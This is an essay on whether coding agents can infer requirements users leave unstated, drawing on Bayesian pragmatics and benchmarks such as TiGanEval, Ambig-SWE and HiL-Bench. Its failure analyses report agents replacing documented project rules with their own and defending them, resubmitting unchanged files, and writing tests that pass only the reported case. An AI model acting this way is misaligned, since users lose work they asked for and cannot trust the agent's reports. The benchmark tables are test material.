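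Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how the company combined 86 services, with about 500,000 lines of code, into one program of about 231,000 lines in roughly two weeks. It ran the same tests on both systems. The old services defined the behaviour, but no one could have learned from them that a single program would suit the company better.

Code generation was the binding constraint on projects like these until agents improved, which is evidence that specification has not always been the tighter limit. Bun had its tests and its old code before agents were good enough to use them, and Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the port by hand. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. The requirements stayed much the same while code became cheaper,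 and projects that nobody would have paid for went ahead.

These two ports are weaker evidence about how often agents succeed, because companies are more likely to publicise ports that work, and both Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents. Nobody repeated either port with a vague description in place of the old program, so the projects cannot show how much the complete requirements contributed.

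They may, however, help explain where companies are using cheaper code. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) lists recent or planned rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, Bun and GitHub, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. If specifications are scarce, companies would probably start with projects that already have one. But a rewrite mostly gives users the program they had before, perhaps with fewer crashes or more speed. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after it switched to the Rust version of Bun, but Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed."

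## Whether agents can infer what users leave unsaid

When an agent ports a program, it can resolve most questions by checking the old version. A request for a new feature is usually only a sentence or two long, so the agent has to infer the rest. It can draw on what the user chose not to mention, the project's files and records, and sometimes what the same user wanted before.

### What silence tells an agent

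Suppose a program can export reports as CSV, a plain table that opens in a spreadsheet, or as PDF, a fixed layout for printing. Suppose also that 60% of its users want CSV and 40% want PDF. One user types "export the report" without naming a format. Users who want CSV leave out the format 90% of the time because they expect a table anyway, while users who want PDF leave it out only 30% of the time because most ask for PDF by name.

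Bayes' rule gives the probability that this user wants CSV:

P(CSV | bare request) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

Out of every 100 users, 66 don't name a format, of whom 54 want CSV and 12 want PDF. A request that names no format raises the probability of CSV from 0.6 to 0.82 because most users who want PDF say so.

Now suppose the users don't know that the program can produce PDFs. Those who would prefer one cannot ask for it, so they send the bare request as often as everyone else:

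(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6.

The missing word gives the agent no information. If half of the users who would prefer a PDF know about the option, that whole group sends the bare request 60% of the time, and the probability that a user who sends it wants a CSV is about 0.69. An agent that assumed everyone who prefers a PDF knew about the option would estimate that probability at 0.82.

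When a user doesn't mention a feature, the omission suggests they don't want it only if they knew it was an option. A programmer who asks for a login page without mentioning password resets may have left them out on purpose, but someone who has never built a login page may not have thought of them.

### Grice and models of pragmatic communication

People make this kind of inference constantly. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is usually cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Similarly, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Speakers can therefore convey more than their words literally mean, and Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. For example, "some of the letters contain cheques" suggests that not all of them do,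 because a speaker who knew that they all did would have said "all".

Grice also expected speakers not to say things for which they lack evidence. This can clash with the demand to be informative. A speaker who has opened only two of three letters cannot say that "all" of them contain cheques, even if they all do, so if she says that "some" do, a listener should not take her to mean "not all".

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, turned this reasoning into a formula:

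P(*s* | *w*, *a*) ∝ P(*w* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s*).

Here *s* is the state of the world, *w* is what the speaker said, and *a* is the part of the world she has seen. The export calculation has the same form, except that *a* is the user's knowledge of the available formats.

The model derives the speaker's probabilities by assuming that she tends to choose words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the truth. "Some" is literally true if one, two or three letters contain cheques, so a literal listener who hears it gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If he hears "all", he gives three cheques a probability of 1. In the simplest version of the model, a speaker who knows that all three letters contain cheques picks between the two words in proportion to these numbers, so she says "some" a quarter of the time. If only one or two letters contain cheques, "some" is the only true word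 she has. A listener who initially thought one, two and three cheques equally likely and hears "some" therefore gives three cheques a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.11.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model on 50 people. In one story, Laura's letters almost always contain cheques. She has looked at one, two or all three of today's letters and reports that some have cheques. Participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, that difference disappeared, at least among participants who accepted that she didn't know the total.

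In a second experiment, which used numbers, Laura looked at two letters and reported one cheque. People then bet little on a total of three cheques but did not clearly favour one over two, so they ruled out only the total she had seen to be false. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, report that such models' predictions consistently match human behaviour.

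The calculation is much harder for software. The letter experiments had a handful of possible totals and about three words, whereas a feature request has countless possible meanings and nobody can list everything the user might have typed instead. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) extended these models to following instructions and noted that the inference is difficult even when the listener has very few possible actions. Bayes' rule is therefore more useful as a standard for judging an agent's guesses than as a description of how a language model produces them.

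### When the project knows more than the user

An agent can look for evidence that the user did not supply. Suppose the export program's folder contains last year's reports, all in PDF, and suppose such a folder exists in 45% of projects whose users want PDF and 5% of those whose users want CSV. From the request alone, the odds were 4.5 to 1 in favour of CSV, so an agent that never opened the folder would export a CSV file with 82% confidence. The folder is nine times as likely if the user wants PDF, so opening it changes the odds to 4.5 to 9 and raises the probability of PDF to 67%.

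*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark that tests whether agents find and use this kind of evidence. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually been charged and only the reply was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, the shop will charge those customers twice.

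Here the stated requirement is to retry after a timeout, while the true requirements also include charging each order exactly once. Liu and colleagues add a third set, the *inferred requirements*, which are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. The agent bases this estimate on the instruction at first and should revise it as it reads files and runs experiments.

The owner did not mention double charges because she didn't know about them, so the agent can learn nothing from her silence. Asking her would not help much either, because the answer is only in the logs. By contrast, the simulated client that Li and colleagues used knew every requirement and could have answered.

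### How TiGanEval works

The benchmark, from October 2026, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements, and a submission passes only if it meets all five. The first instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. It may also contain a mistaken idea about how to solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to convert fully specified tasks into this form. Human experts then checked that the project contained enough evidence to settle every requirement and that no file stated the answer outright. The agent can read and edit files, replay records of past runs, run experiments and question a simulated owner, who answers only from what she knows. It can submit up to four times. After a failed submission, the owner describes one problem she would have noticed, such as a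 double charge, but not the rule behind it.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models. The table gives results for the eight they treated as frontier models. It omits the other four, small open models that mostly failed even with complete instructions.

| Model | Tasks passed, complete instructions | Tasks passed, partial instructions | The same, after four submissions | Requirements met, partial instructions | Requirements met, literal agent |
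|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83% | 19% | 45% | 55% | 31% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% | 69% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% | 66% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% | 58% | 42% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69% | 5% | 28% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61% | 3% | 23% | 42% | 26% |

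The figures are for the first submission, except in the "after four submissions" column. The models passed 61% to 83% of the tasks with complete instructions and 3% to 28% with partial ones. Models that were better at building what an instruction describes were not reliably better at working out what it omits. For example, MiMo-v2.6-Flash had the highest pass rate with complete instructions but trailed three other models with partial ones. The study included no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model, so it does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

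By the *s* × *b* formula, missing requirements lowered the pass rate much more than coding errors did. MiMo-v2.6-Pro built 81% of the tasks correctly when it had all the requirements, so *b* is 0.81. It passed 28% without them, so *s*, the chance that it worked out everything it needed, was about 0.35. Flawless coding would have raised its pass rate from 28% to 35%, while knowing every requirement would have raised it to 81%. But every task was built to contain a gap, and the instructions covered only about 14% of the requirements on average. The results therefore show how well agents fill such gaps, but not how often ordinary requests have them.

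### How much the models inferred

The literal agent in the last column is a control, prompted to treat the owner's words as the complete specification and to infer nothing else. The normal prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence that may be partial or wrong. With the normal prompt, the share of requirements met at the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than with the literal one, depending on the model, so the agents did infer a good deal. The literal agent also met many more requirements than the instructions covered. Sensible code probably satisfies some requirements by accident, and the models may have inferred some things despite the prompt.

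In one task, an owner wants a nightly check that compares each service's settings with an approved list. The owner's message covers one of the five requirements, that the check should ignore the order of the settings and not count a missing value as a change. It does not mention that a fault that clears and later returns needs a new record, or that deleting an approved list must also delete its records. An agent can learn these rules from a short guide in the project and from recordings of four earlier runs.

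GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements at once when the instruction stated them. Given only Marek's message, it met one at its first submission, then three, four and five as he reported problems. It met one requirement without a complaint from him because it had adopted the project's own rules for records instead of just removing the duplicates he had noticed. The more expensive GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at first and never met more, and it submitted unchanged files twice.

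With partial instructions, the models passed 5% to 40% of the software tasks but 0% to 8% of the research tasks. Research tasks were also harder with complete instructions, but the models lost a larger share of their score on them when information was missing. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can often see that a program breaks an unstated rule by running it, while a study with the wrong range of measurements or no proper control runs without an error, so the agent has to find the rule in the records.

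### Evidence that agents saw and did not use

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs with partial instructions, drawn from all 12 models, and gave each one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a rule of its own instead of one the project documents | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the example the owner reported and missed the general rule | 11 |
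| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent repeated itself, ran out of space or otherwise broke down | 24 |

In the two most common kinds of failure apart from breakdowns, the answer was already in the project's documents or on the agent's screen, so access to more information would not have been enough. Most of the breakdowns came from the small open models, and only about 12% of the larger models' runs broke down.

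Complaints from the owner helped, but often weren't enough. After the owner reported a problem, the frontier models met the underlying requirement at the next submission 45% of the time and at the one after that 15% of the time. They met it at neither submission in the other 40% of cases, but in 84% of those, the same model met the requirement when a complete instruction stated it. In one task, the owner reports that a program left a network connection open after a response ended. The requirement also covers responses that fail or that the program abandons halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case may then write a test for that same case, which will pass even though the other cases remain unfixed.

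Many coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it changes any code. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models, and none of them passed more tasks. Luna's pass rate stayed at 3%, Kimi-K3's fell from 22% to 17%, and DeepSeek's fell from 25% to 22%. Those declines are only three tasks and two tasks, but the share of requirements met also fell by 13 points for Kimi-K3 and 11 for DeepSeek, while Luna gained 4. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. Plan mode might work better if it made the agent list the project's documented rules first, since the version tested gave the agent no new reason to look for them.

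### Omissions that nobody planted

Liu and colleagues also estimated how common such gaps are in practice, using sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). This public dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and developers who had chosen to install a tool that records them. The sessions come from more than 700 public code repositories.

In a random sample of 100 sessions, 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Given the sample size, the true share in the dataset is plausibly between about 46% and 66%. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and human annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project before the user stated them.

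The 52% figure probably overestimates what an agent could have known at the start. The annotators counted anything already in the session as evidence, including errors and the agent's own results. They could also read the user's later message, and requirements tend to look obvious once stated. Even if the figure is right, an agent that made every possible inference would have left the user to supply 48% of the later requirements.

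Bug reports and feature requests have gaps too. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) took 163 reports and requests from 31 real projects, without shortening the text, and used the eventual fixes to work out what each had left implicit. They found an average of 4.5 implicit points per task. For example, one report describes a program that removes spaces when it imports TSV files, but does not mention that CSV imports, which use some of the same code, must keep working as before.

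Three coding tools, each paired with six models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model assigned each failure to the stage where the agent first went wrong. Across the 18 combinations, missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4% and planning errors for 5.5% to 17.8%. This supports the view that inferring requirements is a bigger problem than coding, but the method favours that result because a run that missed a requirement counts only as a missed requirement, even if it would also have contained a coding error.

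The agents were best at inferring the general purpose and scope of a change, and worse at details such as how the code should be organised and what its data meant. Claude Code covered 54% of the points about code structure, and Codex covered 42%. Some of these points may matter only for passing the hidden tests, like the function names in the SWE-bench tasks.

A model's ability to infer requirements depends partly on how its tool guides it through the project. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements caused 26% of its runs to fail in Codex and 41% in Claude Code.

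### What users correct

The SWE-chat sessions show how much users do themselves to close the gap between what they ask for and what they want. Baumann and colleagues report that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Across all the tools in the dataset, 59% of agent-written code ended up in the saved version of the project.

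Users object in half of all prompts, but not every objection means that the agent misjudged what they wanted. Some objections supply missing information, such as a data field the agent overlooked. Others report that a feature doesn't work, which may be an ordinary coding error. Most sessions also ended well, with 87.5% rated at least 50 out of 100 for success. But the dataset leaves out sessions whose results users abandoned entirely, and language models assigned both the ratings and the types of objection.

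Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. Users changed the goal in only about 5% to 8% of sessions. Many users apparently knew what they wanted but had not written it all down, which is when inference has the best chance of working. However, they are early adopters who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, so a small business owner who orders a payroll program may behave quite differently.

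Stronger models seem to need fewer corrections. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, with almost half of the tasks coming from SWE-chat. A simulated user has the original user's goals and speaks up only when the agent's progress calls for it. Human judges could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models, passed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, passed 40% and needed 2.17. Models with higher pass rates tended to need fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two measures.

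Either better inference or better coding would produce this pattern, because users correct bugs as well as misunderstandings. Wu and colleagues chose sessions with clear goals and checkable results, keeping fewer than 1% of those they started with, so their tasks include few of the ambiguous requests for which inference matters most. Even so, the best model in the study needed more than one correction on a typical task.

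### Learning one user's preferences

Corrections would cost users less if agents remembered them. In the export example, the 60% figure describes users in general. Suppose the agent knows from past work that this particular user wants CSV only 20% of the time. The bare request then gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43,

so PDF is now the better guess, even though she sent the same three words.

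Developers have had little reason to build agents that learn this way. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers train and test coding agents on isolated tasks, where an agent gains nothing from what it learned in earlier sessions. It describes the "memory" of current agents as often little more than an indexed set of text files.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes four research systems that try to do better. ToM-SWE uses a separate agent to infer a developer's goals and preferences and store them for later. Hedwig learns from earlier sessions how much the agent should do on its own. TRACE turns a developer's corrections into rules that it can enforce on future tasks, and AutoSkill turns recurring preferences into reusable instructions.

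An agent has to decide how broadly a correction applies. Suppose a user says "send this one as a PDF" because the report is for a client who prints everything. An agent that remembers "this user wants PDFs" will wrongly send her next spreadsheet as a PDF. *TellOnce* (2026) tests this with simulated users whose preferences have conditions and exceptions. The agent sees only the corrections these users send. The tests also separate lasting preferences from facts that belong to a single task.

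*AdaptArena* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much past behaviour can reveal about a user's preferences, although it tests agents that use websites rather than write code. Across ten simulated users, a profile reconstructed from a user's past activity covered an average of 52% of that user's true preferences. Real users' preferences might be harder to infer, because the model that generated the simulated activity was told directly what its user preferred, and these instructions may have left traces in its recorded reasoning.

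An agent may know a user's preference and still not act on it. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) takes existing coding tasks and adds requirements based on the user's background. A first-time contributor to a project, for instance, may need the agent to keep the fix separate from other changes, explain it, and report accurately what it tested. These requirements stand in for what such a user would expect. According to the paper, only separate research with people could show whether meeting them makes users more satisfied.

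A user's history helps most with taste and habit, such as file formats, naming or how much explanation to give. It would not have prevented the double charges, because the checkout owner had no preference about a problem she had never heard of. Even a long history can leave a preference unclear, since people who want different things may behave the same way.

### What "reliably" demands

Agents clearly infer some of what users leave out. The thesis that specification is the binding constraint concerns whether they do so reliably, and that is a demanding standard when a task has several unstated requirements. If an agent gets each requirement right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets five right is

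0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

| Chance of getting each requirement right | All 5 right | All 10 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent needs to be about 98% accurate on each requirement to get all five right nine times out of ten. The best model in TiGanEval met 69% of the requirements at its first submission. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed 16% of the tasks. It passed 28% because its failures were concentrated in some of them. This clustering makes the table somewhat too pessimistic, but the effect is too small to make up the difference between 69% and 98%.

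An agent that infers five unstated requirements per task with 90% accuracy gets one wrong every two tasks on average. A mistake that causes a double charge matters far more than one that misplaces a column. The user doesn't know which guesses are wrong, so she has to check all five.

An agent that could identify its weak guesses would be much more useful, even with the same average accuracy. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it has a 99% chance of being right about each of four requirements and a 54% chance of being right about a fifth. Its average is 90%, and without help it would get all five right 52% of the time. If the user settles the fifth requirement, that chance rises to 96%. For an agent with a 90% chance on each requirement, settling one raises the chance of getting all five right only from 59% to 66%. In a quarter of the failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the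 agent had replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it across submissions, so current agents may not be able to identify their weak guesses.

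## When an agent should ask instead of guessing

An agent that recognises a weak guess still has to decide whether to interrupt the user about it. As before, a guess has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a mismatch. If *q* is the cost of a question, mainly the user's time, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *q*.

Suppose a wrong guess takes an hour to fix and a question takes five minutes. An agent that guesses right 80% of the time would spend an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes per guess on fixes, so it should ask. At 95%, the average falls to 3 minutes, so it should guess. The break-even point is about 92%.

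This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a fuller version to ambiguous questions. The agent assigns a probability to each possible interpretation and weighs the benefit of asking against the burden. It can ask only up to a fixed number of questions. In one variant, the simulated user can correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again. Easy correction lowers *c*, which makes guessing more attractive.

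### Irreversible actions and batches of questions

Some mistakes waste far more than an hour. The earlier guess about the shop's past orders wasted four hours on average, although it was 98% likely to be right. With 200 hours of work at stake, the agent should be about 99.96% sure before it skips a five-minute question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask about three times in a session of 400 actions.

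When a task leaves many small choices open, asking about them together can save time even if no single question is worth an interruption. Suppose a task has 20 open choices, and the agent has a 95% chance of guessing each one correctly. If each wrong guess takes an hour to fix, guessing on all 20 leads to an average of 60 minutes of rework. Suppose also that the user needs four minutes to turn her attention to the project and one minute to answer each question. Answering the 20 questions one at a time takes her 100 minutes, but answering them in a single list takes 24, because she has to turn her attention to the project only once.

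Asking questions in batches wastes some answers, because one answer can make another question unnecessary. If the shop owner wants inactive accounts disabled rather than erased, the agent doesn't need to ask what should happen to their past orders.

### When the agent misjudges its own guesses

The rule depends on the true value of *p*, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time but estimates 95%. It expects to lose 3 minutes by guessing but loses 12 on average, 7 more than it would have lost by asking. An agent with the opposite error, right 95% of the time but estimating 80%, asks when it should guess and wastes only 2 minutes on average. Overconfidence is worse when actions are irreversible. If the agent handling the past orders put its chance of being right at 99.99% instead of 98%, it would expect to lose about one minute by guessing, not four hours.

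A strict threshold for asking does not solve this problem, because the model whose judgement is in doubt still scores the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has the agent score how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and requires it to ask whenever the score reaches a set level.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of agents that set up engineering design problems from written briefs, shows that agents can both guess when they should ask and ask when they don't need to. Allowing questions corrected all six of the main model's remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. At five minutes each, those questions would take 225 minutes, so asking would save time only if the average misreading wasted more than about 38 minutes. The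 researchers then limited questions to points that the agent had marked as assumptions. This stopped the unnecessary questions, but three correct results were lost because the agent did not ask about assumptions it had marked.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates three skills: noticing that information is missing, getting it from the user, and using it. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing most of the detail. A second GPT-4o model played the person who reported the issue. It had the full text and could share only what was in it and which files needed changes.

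To test the first skill, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the shortened issue. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest prompt, they told it that questions were critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a shortened issue and how often it asked about a full one.

| Model | Neutral: failed to ask | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly |
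|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked, although it codes about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the original benchmark. These models are now old, and the test counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

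Many gaps in a specification become visible only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half of them software changes and half database queries. Annotators gave each task three to five gaps by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one query concerns "quick pit stops" but sets no time limit. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

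The table counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Queries passed, complete information | Queries passed, agent must ask | Query gaps resolved | Software tasks passed, complete information | Software tasks passed, agent must ask | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
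| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgement about when to ask is "the binding constraint". The *s* × *b* formula gives the same result for these tasks. Perfect questions would raise Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on software tasks from 9% to 69%, while flawless coding would raise it only to about 14%. But the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking and that at least one model usually passed with complete information, so the benchmark could not have shown that coding was the tighter limit. It also does not measure how often real requests have gaps this serious.

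The pass rates also understate how well the agents notice gaps, because passing a task requires resolving every gap. Still, the agents missed most gaps in the software tasks, and only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on those tasks were relevant.

Models can get better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for resolving gaps without asking unnecessary questions. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other.

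Existing models can also do better when one agent detects missing information and another writes the code. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), this division raised the share of tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.2% to 69.4% on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

### Asking a useful question

An agent that notices that information is missing can still ask the wrong question, or ask the user for something it could look up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between asking, investigating and acting. It asks when it doesn't know the user's preference or intention, and investigates when it doesn't know the state of a system or the rules that apply. The checkout that would have charged customers twice called for investigating.

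*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, similarly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's own predictions. Asking the user mainly helps with the first.

In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking questions, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details it could have found in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 learned almost as much from about four questions per issue as Qwen did from six, measured by how much the answers changed what the agent had been told. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user might not know.

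An agent can find a useful question by writing several programs for the same request and comparing how they behave. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) does this and asks only about the differences. For one sorting task, it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, while another tool asked five questions, some of which the request already answered. This method adds a question to Monperrus's test for ambiguity and, like that test, misses any wrong assumption that all the programs share.

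*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well eleven agents ask questions about short programming problems. It used three altered versions of each of 750 problems, one without the goal, one without technical conditions and one with a vague term in place of a precise one, for a total of 2,250 requests. The best agent, GPT5-Coder, asked about 87% of the key points in its first reply. Over a full conversation, it recovered 95% of the missing conditions, each after an average of 1.5 turns, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Agents can therefore ask good questions when the whole problem fits in a few paragraphs and the test expects them to ask.

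In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) also made the agent decide whether to ask. They deleted information from 419 programming tasks, leaving one to three gaps in each. One task asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean 25 or 7 when A is 2 and B is 3. At each turn, the agent must either ask one question or write the program.

Their main score rewards early questions about the gaps. A useful question at turn *i* earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible one. Suppose a task has two gaps and an agent asks a useful question, a useless one and then another useful one. It scores

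(1 + 0 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63) ≈ 0.92.

The ideal total counts only as many questions as the agent asked, so an agent that asks one useful question and stops scores 1 even though it missed the other gap. A second score therefore penalises agents that stop too early or too late.

Across six models, those that coded well were not necessarily good at asking questions. More reasoning before answering improved the code but barely helped the models find gaps in the specification, and their questions became much worse as the number of gaps grew. *CONTRA* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same tasks. Both simple prompting and the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's method, which looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, did better with all four models tested.

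### Asking in time

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by supplying missing information at fixed points in 84 incomplete tasks, across more than 6,000 runs. The agents could not ask questions, so the results measure the value of an answer separately from an agent's ability to notice that information is missing.

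The clearest results come from tasks that use external tools, such as databases, and take 6 to 20 actions. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the task | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
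| The data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the task, because an agent that builds the wrong thing wastes almost all its work. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually, because agents could partly work that out by exploring.

Gulati and colleagues say that any answer after the midpoint of a task is worse than none, but their results for code repair contradict this. When the request omitted a rule or limit, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned it, 81% if they learned it after a tenth of the task and 68% if they learned it after nine tenths. Only 18 of the 84 tasks involved code repair, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But a late answer may be more useful in programming, where an agent can often edit what it has written.

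The researchers also watched 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions freely about incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking late is a clearer fault in GPT-5.2 than asking too often. Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier", but every task had something missing, so 52% is not obviously too high.

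Asking everything at the start would not work either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database. An agent should therefore settle the goal after exploring briefly and ask about narrower points as it finds them. It can still batch questions that come up together.

### Using the answer

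In another part of Ambig-SWE, agents had to question the simulated reporter before solving a shortened issue. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, while DeepSeek-v2 managed 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from their questions, but Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. Much of that difference is probably coding skill, since Haiku 3.5 also solves fewer issues when both models have the full text.

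Qwen 3 Coder sometimes failed to use the answers to its questions. It asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks to test longer conversations. A simulated user, modelled on the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat, has the complete requirements for each task. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals further requirements one at a time.

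| Model | Tasks passed, complete instructions | Tasks passed, conversation | Cost per task, complete instructions | Cost per task, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

The two best models lost about half of their successes, mostly for reasons other than missing information. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 runs. Coding errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, and requirements the simulated user never mentioned made up about 12%.

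Most of these failures are implementation gaps, since the user had stated the requirement. Dialogue can narrow the specification gap and still leave the user with a worse program than complete instructions would have produced. Part of the problem is that the user disclosed requirements gradually. In a matched comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 29.3% of the tasks instead of 22.7% with a simpler simulated user, who introduced requirements when the agent asked, but this was still far below 50.7%.

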